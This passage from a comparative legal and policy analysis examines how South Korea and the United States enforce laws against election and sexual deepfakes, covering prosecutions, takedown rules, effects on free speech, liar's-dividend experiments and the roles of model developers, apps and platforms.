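The election ban has led to far fewer cases. For the June 2026 local elections, police investigated 87 people over deepfakes and referred 26 to prosecutors, according to 최 (2026), in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*. For the 2025 presidential election, they investigated 26 people and referred three. The 2026 figures are final because the six-month limit for prosecuting most election crimes expired on 3 December.

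The increase does not prove that election deepfakes became three times as common. A presidential election is one contest, while local elections involve thousands of candidates, from governor to local councillor, and many of them run their own campaigns with little legal advice. Police also investigated 8,192 people for election crimes of all kinds, about twice the 4,076 investigated in the previous local elections. A reform had given police sole responsibility for these cases for the first time, and they assigned 2,096 officers to dedicated teams.

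Police investigated 2,546 people for spreading false statements and other smear campaigning, about 29 times as many as for deepfakes. Prosecutors charged 254 people in the smear category, according to *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명* (윤, 2026). Police and prosecutors count differently, so these figures don't establish that one in ten suspects was charged. Police counted 8,192 people under investigation for all election crimes, while prosecutors counted 6,729 suspects, and the two may not have categorized cases in the same way.

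Prosecutors report charging 38.2 percent of election suspects after the 2022 local elections and 28.9 percent after those of 2026, although the number charged rose from 1,448 to 1,947. The rate could have fallen because more of the complaints were weak, or because prosecutors had less power to fill gaps in the evidence. Neither set of figures shows how many of the 26 people referred over deepfakes faced trial.

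The ban is enforced mostly by deleting posts. The National Election Commission counted 388 unlawful deepfake posts in the general election of April 2024. In the 2025 presidential election, it asked platforms to remove more than 10,000. There were only three referrals in that election, so someone who posted an unlawful deepfake was very unlikely to be prosecuted but very likely to lose the post if officials noticed it. One clip can appear in hundreds of posts, so there were probably far fewer than 10,000 offenders. Still, the figures suggest that the threat of seven years in prison matters less than the power to have material taken down before people vote.

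### The American record

The United States has no totals comparable to those from South Korea's crackdown. State and local police handle most cases, and national crime statistics do not count deepfakes separately, so the record consists of individual prosecutions and lawsuits.

Federal prosecutors in Ohio won the first known conviction under the Take It Down Act. In April 2026, James Strahler of Columbus pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children. The other crimes carry longer maximum sentences than publishing a forgery, so in a case like this the new offence adds fairly little to the punishment, though it describes the wrong done to the women in the pictures more accurately. Its value will be clearer when prosecutors charge someone whose only crime was publishing a forgery.

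The Act's 48-hour removal rule for platforms took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. The rule has been in force for about six months, which is too short for a contested penalty case to pass through the courts, so it's too early to judge whether the threat of penalties works on companies that would rather fight than comply.

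State cases often involve teenagers, as in South Korea. In Pennsylvania, prosecutors charged two boys in juvenile court over hundreds of fake nudes of about 60 girls, most of them pupils at Lancaster Country Day School. In Lafourche Parish, Louisiana, a school expelled a 13-year-old victim after she hit a boy she accused of showing people a fake nude of her. She was the only person to face any official consequence until several weeks later, when the authorities charged two boys under a state law on AI-generated images.

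In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes, relying largely on California's unfair competition law. Several sites went offline or stopped serving Californians, and one company agreed to pay $100,000. Some of the operators were abroad, and a blocked site can return under a new name. Still, a suit of this kind can affect thousands of users at once, while prosecuting one teenager affects only that user and whoever hears about the case.

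### The robocalls in Biden's voice

The best-known American case over an election deepfake concerned calls made before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024, in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer was working for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, but the Phillips campaign denied any knowledge of the calls, and Kramer said he had acted alone to warn people about AI.

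New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression, a felony, and with impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls, so the jury had to decide whether they broke the state's laws. The national Democratic Party had refused to recognise the primary because New Hampshire held it too early, and Biden's name was not on the ballot. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll in which nobody could suppress votes, and that Biden was not a candidate in it. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count.

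Juries do not give reasons, and the unusual status of that primary makes the verdict a weak guide to other cases. But the verdict does illustrate a drawback of tying laws to narrow harms. The state had a confession, a recording and a list of the numbers called, but failed to persuade a jury that the conduct met the definition of either crime. Korean prosecutors would have had less to prove under Article 82-8 of the Election Act, which requires neither a suppressed vote nor an impersonated candidate.

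The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, had more success, at least in imposing penalties. In September 2024 it fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not the false voice. The calls had displayed the telephone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. A telephone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. After his acquittal, Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay his fine, and the commission has to rely on the Justice Department to collect such debts in court.

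The fine avoided the difficulties of *United States v. Alvarez* because a ban on disguising a caller's number to cause harm does not require officials to judge a political message. It also depended on Kramer's use of the telephone. If he had posted the same recording on social media, there would have been no caller ID to falsify and no telephone company to fine.

### Fewer cases, more material

Korean police have claimed some success in deterring sexual deepfakes. In June 2026 they said the public now firmly understood that these are a serious crime that always leads to punishment, according to 장 (2026), in *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*. In November they attributed the fall in cases to heavier penalties and a government-wide effort. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) reports data from the content regulator that suggest otherwise.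 People and agencies sent the regulator 23,109 sexual deepfakes for review in 2024 and 15,808 in 2025, then 17,378 in just the first eight months of 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases police recorded, January to October | 964 (to 25 October) | 1,603 | 1,176 |
| Items sent to the regulator, average per month | 1,926 | 1,317 | 2,172 (to August) |

Publicity probably explains much of the rise in deepfake reports to South Korean police in 2024. In late August that year, news spread of Telegram rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of women and girls they knew, and police announced a crackdown. Police had received 812 reports by 25 September, 367 of them in the four weeks since the crackdown began, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). Reports rose from fewer than two a day before the crackdown to about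 13 a day after it. Offending is very unlikely to have increased sevenfold so quickly. Many victims had probably just learned that such rooms existed, or that police would now take a complaint seriously.

By 25 October the total had reached 964, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024), so the rate had dropped back to about five a day. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year* credited active policing for the slowdown, but some of it would have happened anyway as the backlog of old cases shrank and news coverage declined.

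The timing also counts against the idea that heavier penalties caused the fall in cases in 2026. The new penalties took effect on 16 October 2024, and police recorded more cases in the following year. Part of that increase came from the new crimes of keeping and watching sexual deepfakes. Cases then fell in 2026 while the penalties stayed the same, so either something else changed or the penalties took a year or more to deter people.

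If enforcement deterred offenders, the risk of getting caught is a more likely reason than longer sentences. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, and a higher maximum sentence means little to teenagers who will probably end up in juvenile court. The risk of getting caught did increase. Telegram, which had long ignored Korean police, began to supply some user data in late 2024, undercover operations multiplied, and schools told pupils about classmates whom police had caught. By 2026, teenage boys who had assumed that anonymous accounts were safe had reason to doubt it.

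The overall crime figures offer some evidence that sexual deepfakes really declined. Police recorded 4,411 online sex crimes in the second crackdown, against 4,413 in the first. Sexual deepfake cases fell by 385, but illegal filming rose by 258 and the distribution of other illegal sexual videos by 324. If victims had grown tired of reporting, or police had lost interest, those categories should have shrunk too. The comparison is imperfect because police have published slightly inconsistent totals for deepfakes, with more cases for January to October 2026 than for a longer period that includes those months. As fakes become more realistic, officers may also sometimes log them as genuine recordings.

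Teenagers' share of deepfake suspects fell from 80 percent in the first nine months of 2024 to 62 percent in the 2025 crackdown and 59 percent in the one after it. Warnings in schools may have deterred some teenagers. But undercover operations and the pursuit of buyers would also bring in more adults, which would lower the teenage share even if no teenager had stopped offending.

Police officers do not all sound equally confident. Two months after the police announcement about public awareness, Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in Seoul, told a forum that many young suspects still said they had not known it was a serious offence. His remark does not refute the police claim, because the law by definition failed to deter the people who get caught, and they have an obvious reason to plead ignorance. The case of the traffic officer is harder to dismiss. If the allegations are true, he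 kept making deepfakes for almost two years after the penalties rose, despite an earlier investigation and even though he knew the law from his job.

The regulator's figures count items rather than offences, and one person can produce or collect many items. The traffic officer's 2,600 deepfakes equal about a sixth of the number the regulator received in 2025. A single video copied to fifty sites may lead to fifty reviews without any new victim or offender. The total also depends on how hard victims' advocates and officials look for material, and the regulator's reorganisation in October 2025 may have affected it too.

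So fewer Koreans may have made sexual deepfakes in 2026 while more copies circulated. Tools have also improved, and someone who could once make a few crude composites in an evening can now make hundreds of convincing ones. The amount of material matters more to victims than the number of offenders. In 2025 a state-run support centre handled more than 352,000 requests for help with digital sex crimes of all kinds, over 90 percent of them for removing material, according to Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*. The centre had 3,052 clients aged 19 or under, up from 111 in 2018, its first year. Some of that growth must come from more people learning that the centre exists.

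South Korea created its original deepfake offence in 2020 after outrage over the Nth Room case, in which men on Telegram coerced women and girls into making sexual material. *Analysis of Changes in Digital Sex Crimes and Evaluation of Policy Implementation* (Kim, Kim and Hong, 2024), a study by a government research institute, evaluated the wider reforms four years later. The new offence did not stop sexual deepfakes from spreading. The number sent to the regulator rose from 1,913 in 2021 to 7,187 in 2023, before the scandal of 2024 drew attention to them. Image generators became cheap and easy to use in those years, so the law may have slowed the increase without reversing it. Repeated anonymous surveys asking students whether they had made or received such images would measure the trend better than the official figures, which depend on who complains and whom police catch.

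### Local suspects and foreign servers

Min argues that Korean law deters people in South Korea better than people abroad. In one of Min's examples, North Korea runs thousands of anonymous accounts through servers in several countries to disrupt a South Korean election. Even if investigators traced the accounts to Pyongyang, they could not arrest the people running them.

Investigations into sexual deepfakes depend heavily on foreign companies. Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 15,466, or 58 percent, according to Jung's report on the forum. Answers are not always useful, since a company may reply that it deleted the records or never collected them. Without the data, police may be unable to identify the person behind a username, even when they have a victim and a picture.

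Removal is harder still. Kim Byung-joon, who leads the regulator's team against the spread of such material, told the forum that overseas sites rarely comply with requests and that "there is no practical way to compel them". When a site does not comply, the regulator asks Korean internet providers to block it, but the original file stays online. Site operators have also evaded blocks by using content delivery networks, which keep temporary copies of a site on servers closer to its users. The companies that run these networks now have a legal duty to help prevent distribution, but police have so far said only that they hope this will make blocking more effective.

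Domestic companies are easier to supervise, but foreign ones vary. Large platforms, including Google and the Korean firms Naver and Kakao, removed or blocked about 140,000 illegally filmed or fabricated sexual items in 2025, according to *'성 착취물' 등 불법영상 14만여 건 삭제·차단* (장, 2026). Multinationals with offices, advertisers and users in Seoul have reasons to cooperate, unlike anonymous sites that earn their money from gambling advertisements.

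Arresting the operators of illegal sites probably achieved more than the number of arrests suggests. Only 38 of the 3,430 people police arrested in the second crackdown ran such sites, which at first seems to confirm Min's argument. But police detained 16 of the 38, froze 3.35 billion won in proceeds, and shut down about 70 sites or deleted the original videos from them. A joint operation with seven other Asian countries in the spring led to 225 arrests over child exploitation material. An operator who rents a server abroad may still live in Korea, speak Korean and collect money through Korean accounts, and each of these gives police a lead that does not depend on the server's owner.

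Arrest figures also overstate teenagers' responsibility for the problem. A pupil who uses a personal phone to send classmates a fake of another classmate leaves witnesses and evidence at school, while a careful adult who hides behind a foreign service leaves much less. Police report that most deepfake suspects are in their teens and twenties, but that covers only the suspects they found, and some of the unsolved cases must involve people who were better at hiding.

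For sexual deepfakes, though, reaching local offenders achieves a lot, because the offender is often someone the victim knows. Former partners made up 42 percent of offenders in cases of illegal filming and fabricated sexual images, according to government data in 이데일리's *디지털 성범죄 가해자 42%가 ‘전 애인’…친밀관계 성폭력 ‘경고등’* (2026), and their share had more than tripled in three years. The figure combines deepfakes with genuine recordings, which former partners are more likely to have. But Korean police can reach a classmate or former boyfriend in Korea, and stopping that person may prevent the images from being made at all.

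Min's argument is stronger for elections. A foreign government does not need to know any voter or candidate, and it can ignore the threat of a Korean prison. Police investigated 87 people in 2026, but we cannot infer from that figure whether foreign governments ran campaigns, because a well-hidden campaign would also leave few suspects. Deleting the posts is the only remedy likely to come in time, and the election commission needs the help of foreign platforms to do it.

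American law has begun to help with sexual deepfakes. Korean police plan to cite the Take It Down Act when they ask American companies to remove images of Korean victims, 장 reports. The Act does not limit its protection to Americans, but a company must remove an image within 48 hours only after the victim, or someone acting for the victim, sends a valid request. This duty applies to sites and apps that publish users' content or intimate images, so it may not cover companies that only rent out server space. Police say they will approach hosting companies, which could refuse.

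Cho also wants South Korea to post liaison officers in countries where large platforms have their headquarters, and to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty whose members help one another preserve and obtain electronic evidence. The Council of Europe invited South Korea to join in 2023. The United States is already a member, so joining could speed up requests to American companies. But the two countries' laws would still differ, and governments often refuse to help investigate conduct that is lawful in their own country. Korean police could therefore expect the most help in finding people who post sexual deepfakes, less in finding people who only watch them, and the least in finding people who make campaign parodies.

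## What the laws cost speech

Laws against deepfakes and false statements can suppress lawful speech in four ways, and each would leave different evidence:

- Courts may punish speech that did no harm. Convictions would show this, read alongside what the defendants actually said.
- Investigations may burden people who broke no law. The evidence would be searches, travel bans, legal bills and the years that pass before an acquittal.
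- People may keep quiet because they fear either of these. Nobody records the jokes people decide not to post, so researchers need surveys, experiments or comparisons of behaviour before and after a law changes.
- Platforms may delete lawful posts to avoid trouble. Someone outside the company would have to check a sample of the deleted posts.

South Korea has produced plenty of evidence of the first two. Evidence of self-censorship and over-removal is limited in both countries, and much of it is anecdotal.

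### Critics of Korean presidents

Korean prosecutors and police have pursued critics of presidents from both main parties. Apart from the Minerva case, these are among the best known:

| Critic | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Producers of *PD Notebook*, a television programme | Defaming officials in a 2008 broadcast on American beef | Acquitted by three courts, the last in 2011 |
| Chung Bong-ju, a former legislator and podcaster | False claims about the presidential candidate Lee Myung-bak in 2007 | One year in prison, upheld in 2011 |
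| Tatsuya Kato, a Japanese newspaper's Seoul bureau chief | Defaming President Park Geun-hye in a 2014 column | Acquitted in 2015 |
| Kim Jeong-sik, an activist | Insulting President Moon Jae-in in leaflets in 2019 | Moon withdrew the complaint in 2021 |
| Journalists at the news site Newstapa | Defaming Yoon Suk-yeol in a report days before the 2022 election | Indicted in 2024, with the trial still running a year later |

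Chung is the only one of them who went to prison after a conviction. He served a year for accusing Lee of involvement in a stock-manipulation scandal at an investment firm called BBK. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld Lee's conviction for bribery and for embezzling from DAS, a car-parts maker that had invested in BBK. Lee had always denied owning DAS. His conviction did not prove what Chung had said about BBK, but voters in 2007 had good reason to ask about Lee's business dealings.

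For the others, the main burden was the investigation. Kato had repeated rumours about where President Park was on the day the Sewol ferry sank. The judge found the rumours false but acquitted Kato, who by then had spent eight months barred from leaving the country. In the Newstapa case, prosecutors searched the newsroom and looked up the telephone subscriber details of about 3,000 people, including journalists and opposition politicians. They said the lookups were a lawful way to identify the people a suspect had been in contact with. Even so, the lookups might make sources hesitate to call reporters.

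The acquittals suggest that wrongful convictions are less common than wrongful investigations, and defenders of the laws can cite them as proof that judges protect critics. But these cases are famous because the targets were famous, so we can't infer from them how often police investigate ordinary critics or how those investigations end. None of them involved synthetic media. The closest case is the edited video of President Yoon, which the regulator blocked before any court considered it.

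Satirists have also faced charges under laws that don't concern falsehood. In 2012 the artist Lee Ha put up posters of Park Geun-hye, then a presidential candidate, as Snow White holding a poisoned apple. Prosecutors charged him under the Election Act's limits on campaign posters, and the Supreme Court confirmed his acquittal in 2014. A realistic AI version of the same joke would now be riskier, because the 90-day deepfake ban has no exception for satire. The ban therefore punishes some harmless speech even when officials apply it correctly.

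### Measuring self-censorship

International ratings are a poor guide to how much people censor themselves. Reporters Without Borders ranked South Korea 43rd for press freedom in 2022 and 61st in 2025. The United States, which rarely prosecutes defamation, ranked similarly, at 42nd and 57th. The rankings combine law with politics, economics and journalists' safety, so they cannot isolate the effect of a single crime. Freedom House, an American group that rates civil liberties, has classed the American internet as "free" and South Korea's as "partly free", with criminal defamation among its reasons. That rating is an expert judgment about the law and doesn't measure how many people stayed silent.

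Better evidence comes from a different Korean rule, which required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments from 2007 until the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012. Woo Ji-sook, a researcher at Seoul National University, compared posts on a popular forum before and after the rule took effect and found that far fewer people took part, while abuse declined little. The study shows that legal exposure can silence ordinary users without removing much of the speech the law was aimed at. A deepfake law probably has a smaller effect on speech, because it affects only people who make or share deepfakes, while losing anonymity affects every post.

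There seems to be no published survey of whether the election ban or the revised Network Act has stopped Koreans from posting. Park Jin-wan, who supports the revised Act, warns that damages of five times the loss could deter people without an institution behind them from publishing truths inconvenient to the powerful. This is only a prediction, but it is plausible, since a newspaper has lawyers and a YouTuber may not.

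### Removals under the revised Network Act

Korean platforms were blocking disputed posts long before July 2026. An older rule in the Network Act lets people who say a post defames them or invades their privacy ask the platform to block it for up to 30 days. By the government's count, platforms blocked about 450,000 posts this way in 2014. The number shows how readily companies block posts when leaving them up brings only risk. Many of the complaints may have been justified, but nobody checked how many of the posts were lawful.

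The revised Act creates a similar temptation. 서효빈, a reporter at the news site iNews24, points out that a platform must decide at once whether to keep a post, while a final court ruling may take years. A post about a current scandal may be of little use by then. Park Jin-wan adds that YouTube prioritizes reports from government agencies. If a whistleblower and an agency accuse each other of lying, the agency could get the whistleblower's video removed quickly while continuing to make its own case.

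On 7 July, the day the Act took effect, posts that claimed to show text censored under the new law spread on social media. The Broadcasting Media Communications Commission said the claim was false and that someone had deliberately edited the posts, according to 서 (2026), in *'검열됐다' SNS 루머 확산…방미통위 "가짜뉴스 처벌법과 무관"*. A screenshot of a missing post is therefore weak evidence of over-removal unless someone can establish who removed the post and why.

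The best figures so far come from KISO, the industry body that Korean platforms send difficult cases to. Its committee had finished its first 23 reviews by 2 September and ordered no removals (이데일리, *KISO, 허위조작정보 심의 첫 공개…삭제 결정은 '0건'*, 2026). KISO explained that a post does not breach the Act just because it is false. It also said that the feared chilling effect had not appeared in its cases (변, *허위·조작 KISO 첫 심의 23건 모두 '해당없음'…3가지 요건 충족 안돼*, 2026).

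On 22 September KISO reviewed 11 more posts and found that three met the definition. One advertised earthen beds by claiming that concrete floor heating had given South Korea the world's highest rate of tuberculosis. Another passed off photographs of a different company's building work as the advertiser's own. The third used an AI-made newspaper page to distort the history of the 1980 Gwangju uprising, in which soldiers killed civilians protesting against military rule. KISO asked its members to delete or block all three.

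Three removals in 34 reviews is a restrained record, and two of the three were dishonest advertisements that most countries' consumer laws would cover. The Gwangju case is closer to political speech. The Act still leaves people free to argue about the uprising after a forged newspaper page is removed, although a separate Korean law has made it a crime since 2021 to spread falsehoods about it. The forgery also makes the case easier to decide, because KISO doesn't have to settle every question about what happened in 1980 to establish that no newspaper printed the page.

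These figures cover only the posts that platforms could not decide about. Before the Act took effect, a Naver representative told Jung that the company expected to send ambiguous cases to KISO "quite a lot" in the early stages. KISO conducted only 34 reviews in eleven weeks, so either few reports were ambiguous or the platforms settled most of the ambiguous ones themselves. If they did so by deleting posts, KISO would not have seen any posts they deleted by mistake.

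Neither critics nor the government can yet show how common over-removal is, because the government lacks data from some of the nine designated companies. On 8 September the legislator Kim Seon-min said that only one of them, DC Inside, had supplied its policy and operating data (서, 2026, *플랫폼 9곳 중 1곳만 자율규제 자료 제출…방미통위원장 "강제수단 미비"*). The media regulator's chair, Kim Jong-cheol, replied that the commission lacked the means to compel the others. By 11 October all five Korean companies had answered a government request for data, but the four foreign ones had not, according to 이데일리.

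### Possession, viewing and the work of reporters

Defenders of the law on sexual deepfakes often say that it restricts almost no speech. This is close to true for making and posting them. A realistic sexual image of a classmate adds nothing to public debate that the poster could not express in another way. Nude images used as political commentary are a rare exception.

The crimes of possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes are harder to defend in this way, because some people need to look at the material to expose it. In 2019 two student journalists who called themselves Team Flame entered Telegram rooms and documented the abuse that became the Nth Room case. In August 2024 the newspaper Hankyoreh reported on a Telegram channel with about 220,000 members that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. Reporters who do this work now must view material they know to be illegal, and may have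 to save it as evidence, so intent would be easy to prove.

Article 14-2 of the Sexual Crimes Act has no exemption for journalists, researchers or people helping a victim collect evidence. They would have to rely on Article 20 of the Criminal Act, which excuses conduct that accepted social rules allow. Prosecutors would probably leave a responsible reporter alone, and there seems to be no publicly known prosecution of a journalist for viewing sexual deepfakes. But a freelancer or student without an editor to vouch for the work has less reason to feel safe. The National Assembly could solve most of this problem by adding an exemption for reporting, research and victim support.

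Searches are another burden, since a phone that police examine for fakes also holds private messages, photographs and contacts. The number of searches that found nothing would show how much this affects innocent people, but police announce the numbers of suspects and arrests instead.

### What American litigation has identified

American lawsuits describe in detail how deepfake laws could harm speech, but most of this harm never occurred because judges blocked the laws early. California's law on deceptive election media, AB 2839, was in force for about two weeks before Judge Mendez issued a preliminary injunction in October 2024. The law professor Eric Goldman explains the ruling in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-"Political Deepfakes" Law (AB 2839) Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*. Mendez thought the law could reach nearly any digitally altered content about an election, and he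 called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel".

Mendez left the law's disclosure rule for audio-only material in place and suggested that labelling requirements might survive on their own. He therefore objected more to the law's breadth than to regulating deepfakes. Goldman, who opposes such laws more generally, worries about partisan enforcement. In a small example from Montana, candidates used the state's deepfake law to start an investigation of a hostile committee during a campaign. In Minnesota, however, the Eighth Circuit found no evidence that the law had discouraged people from sharing the Harris video.

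Even laws about sexual images can be too broad. In July 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block a Minnesota ban on "nudification" software, which removes people's clothes in pictures. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks people who use such apps deserve to be shunned, but argues that the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

### Can people abuse the 48-hour rule?

The most serious American warnings about sexual deepfake law concern the Take It Down Act's removal process. A person who asks a platform to remove an intimate image must sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it. The Act does not require the platform to hear from the person who posted the image, and it sets no specific penalty for a false request. A platform risks a federal penalty if it leaves up an unlawful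 image, but is immune from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The Act's criminal offence has an exception for matters of public concern that the removal rule lacks.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned before the Act passed that people would use this process to remove lawful speech. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of image abuse, had similar concerns, although it had campaigned for years to make such abuse a crime. President Trump gave critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

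Experience with copyright supports the warning. In 2016 Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, mostly sent to Google's search engine. They questioned the validity of nearly 30 percent, and about one request in 25 targeted material that did not match the work it claimed to protect. American copyright law lets the poster object and allows suits over knowing misrepresentation, but the Take It Down Act does neither. However, automated systems sent most of those copyright requests, and a human reviewer can usually see whether a reported image shows a naked person. False reports are therefore more likely to succeed against lawful pornography, art and news photographs than against political speech without nudity.

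The data published so far do not show how much lawful speech the Act has suppressed. The Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can report companies that miss the deadline. These reports will help the agency find platforms that remove too little. The Act provides no equivalent procedure for people whose lawful pictures were removed, so official figures could make the system look better than it is. No public count of false requests appears to exist.

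### The speech that deepfakes suppress

A sexual deepfake can silence its victim more effectively than a law could. In 2018 someone circulated a fake pornographic video of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who had criticised the government. She later wrote that it had made her much more cautious online and led her to censor herself. During the Korean scandal of August 2024, many women and girls deleted photographs of themselves from social media. These accounts are anecdotal, but they are more direct than most evidence about the chilling effect of laws because they describe people withdrawing from public life in response to particular images.

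Larger studies cover online abuse in general. A survey published by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists in 2020 covered 901 journalists in 125 countries. Of the women, 73 percent had experienced online violence. As a result, 30 percent said they had censored themselves on social media, 20 percent had withdrawn from all online interaction and 2 percent had left journalism. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may overstate how common abuse is. The survey also counted threats and insults, so it doesn't show how many women were silenced by deepfakes alone.

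Female politicians are common targets. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, reported finding more than 35,000 mentions on deepfake websites of non-consensual intimate images of 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. This is good evidence of who gets targeted, but not that anyone resigned or decided against standing. In Northern Ireland, Cara Hunter was the subject of a fake sexual video weeks before the 2022 Assembly election and won her seat by 14 votes. She stayed in politics and campaigned for a change in the law, but nobody can count the women who decided not to stand after seeing what happened to her.

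Laws that protect victims may increase speech. In a 2019 study, Jonathon Penney and Danielle Citron asked more than 1,200 American adults how they would react to a law against online harassment, and found that it might encourage women in particular to speak and take part online. The law was hypothetical, and people do not always act as they say they would. The usual evidence for a chilling effect has the same weakness, so anyone who accepts that evidence has reason to take this finding seriously too.

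### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also make true speech less effective, because a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The best test of this "liar's dividend" is a set of five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024 by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. Participants learned about real political scandals from text or video. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation, either by suggesting that nobody could know what was true or by blaming political opponents. Others saw an apology or no response.

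Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician when the evidence was text, and they worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They were largely ineffective when participants saw a video, which is the situation people worry about most. The denials also did not reduce general trust in the media. But the experiments took place before convincing AI video became cheap to make, and viewers who now see fakes every week may be more willing to doubt a real video.

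Two other studies suggest how this could happen. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. Only one version revealed that the video was fake. Overall, 16 percent of participants believed that Obama had said the words and 33 percent were unsure. People who saw the versions without the explanation were more likely to be unsure, and people who were unsure had less trust in news on social media.

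In two online experiments in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warnings about deepfakes did not help participants spot manipulated political videos but made them more likely to disbelieve genuine ones. Public campaigns that only tell people to be suspicious may therefore help dishonest politicians. In a 2024 South Korean government survey that Park Jin-wan cites, more than 40 percent of people could not reliably tell real news from fake, so many voters there may already be unsure.

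In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was made with AI. Thousands of people had attended, and other photographs and videos showed them. A recording made by one person in a private room would have no crowd of witnesses or other footage to confirm it.

None of these experiments compared countries with strong and weak deepfake laws, so they do not show that a ban would reduce the liar's dividend. A ban might help if it made fakes so rare that viewers could trust most videos again. It could also help liars, because a Korean candidate caught on a genuine recording could report it as an unlawful deepfake, and voters would have to wait while election officials established that it was real. Publishing the original file and evidence of its origin would answer the denial more directly than a prosecution.

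### Weighing the costs by type

The case for punishing people who make or post sexual deepfakes is strong even if one counts only effects on speech, because the images take away some of the victims' freedom to appear in public and add almost nothing to public debate. Some related rules are harder to justify without safeguards. Possession and viewing offences need protection for people who expose abuse, and removal rules need a way to correct false requests. These safeguards would do victims little harm, provided an image stayed down while the platform considered an objection.

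South Korea's ban on election deepfakes clearly restricts speech, since it prohibits labelled, accurate and consensual material, but its benefit is uncertain. Vaccari and Chadwick's results suggest that a fake can mislead some viewers and confuse more of them, but not that it changes their votes. A narrower law against realistic fakes presented as genuine would keep most of the benefit while restricting less speech. The American approach protects the Harris parody, but it leaves a candidate with few quick remedies against a serious forgery that some voters will believe.

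Punishing false claims about public figures outside these two areas poses the greatest risk to critics, as shown by the prosecutions of Chung, Kato and the *PD Notebook* producers, in which the authorities had to judge disputed statements about people in power. A rule limited to forged recordings would avoid most such judgments and leave reporters free to make accusations in their own words, though it would still need an exception for obvious satire. Fraud with a cloned voice is the easiest case, because the law can punish the theft without restricting anyone's opinion.

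## Speaker, platform or developer: what each approach means for generative AI

Suppose a man uploads a photograph from a colleague's public social media account to an app advertised as able to undress anyone, which runs on an image model trained by another company, and then posts the result on a social network. Korean law punishes the man most severely and requires little of the companies that built the tool beyond a label. American federal criminal law does not apply to him until he posts the picture, but several states are trying to hold companies responsible for how they design such tools.

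### Four chances to stop a picture

| Party | What it can do | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Keep nude images out of the training data and build in refusals | Labelling duty; a crime only if it intends to help an offender | Mostly lawsuits over design and safety claims |
| App operator | Reject photographs of real people and block certain prompts | The same labelling duty; may count as a maker of the picture | A ban in Minnesota; consumer protection suits elsewhere |
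| User | Not make or post it | Up to 7 years in prison for either | Up to 2 years for posting; making it is legal in many states |
| Platform | Remove it and look for copies | Must remove it promptly after a report | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request |

A developer has the most control when it runs the model on its own servers, where it can check each picture before the user sees it. It loses that control if it publishes the model for anyone to download, because users can retrain the model on pornography and delete the checks.

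The operator of an app designed to undress people in photographs is easier to blame than the developer of a general model. The operator receives a photograph and returns an altered one, so Korean prosecutors could argue that the operator edited it and directly violated Article 14-2 of the Sexual Crimes Act. But many operators are abroad. South Korea's Criminal Act covers crimes that foreigners commit abroad against Koreans only if the conduct was also illegal where it took place, and making a sexual deepfake of an adult is legal in much of the United States.

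These apps have many users. Sixteen such sites received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to material that RAINN, an American group against sexual violence, gave Minnesota legislators. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites the figure in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In one study, fewer than half of the apps prompted users to say whether the person in the photograph had consented. Such a prompt would deter some users, but an app has no easy way to check the answer.

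Since the Nth Room case, Korea's Telecommunications Business Act has required platforms to delete or block sexual deepfakes without delay once someone reports them. Larger platforms must also compare uploads with a database of known illegal material, which can detect copies of images already in the database but not new images.

### South Korea's labelling law

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and to label what it produces. If the output is sound, an image or video that is "difficult to distinguish from reality", users must be able to recognise clearly that AI made it. The Election Act's deepfake ban uses almost the same phrase. Neither law requires the material to show a real person, so under the AI Basic Act a realistic AI-generated video of a flood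 that never happened needs a label. Artistic works can carry the notice in a way that does not spoil them.

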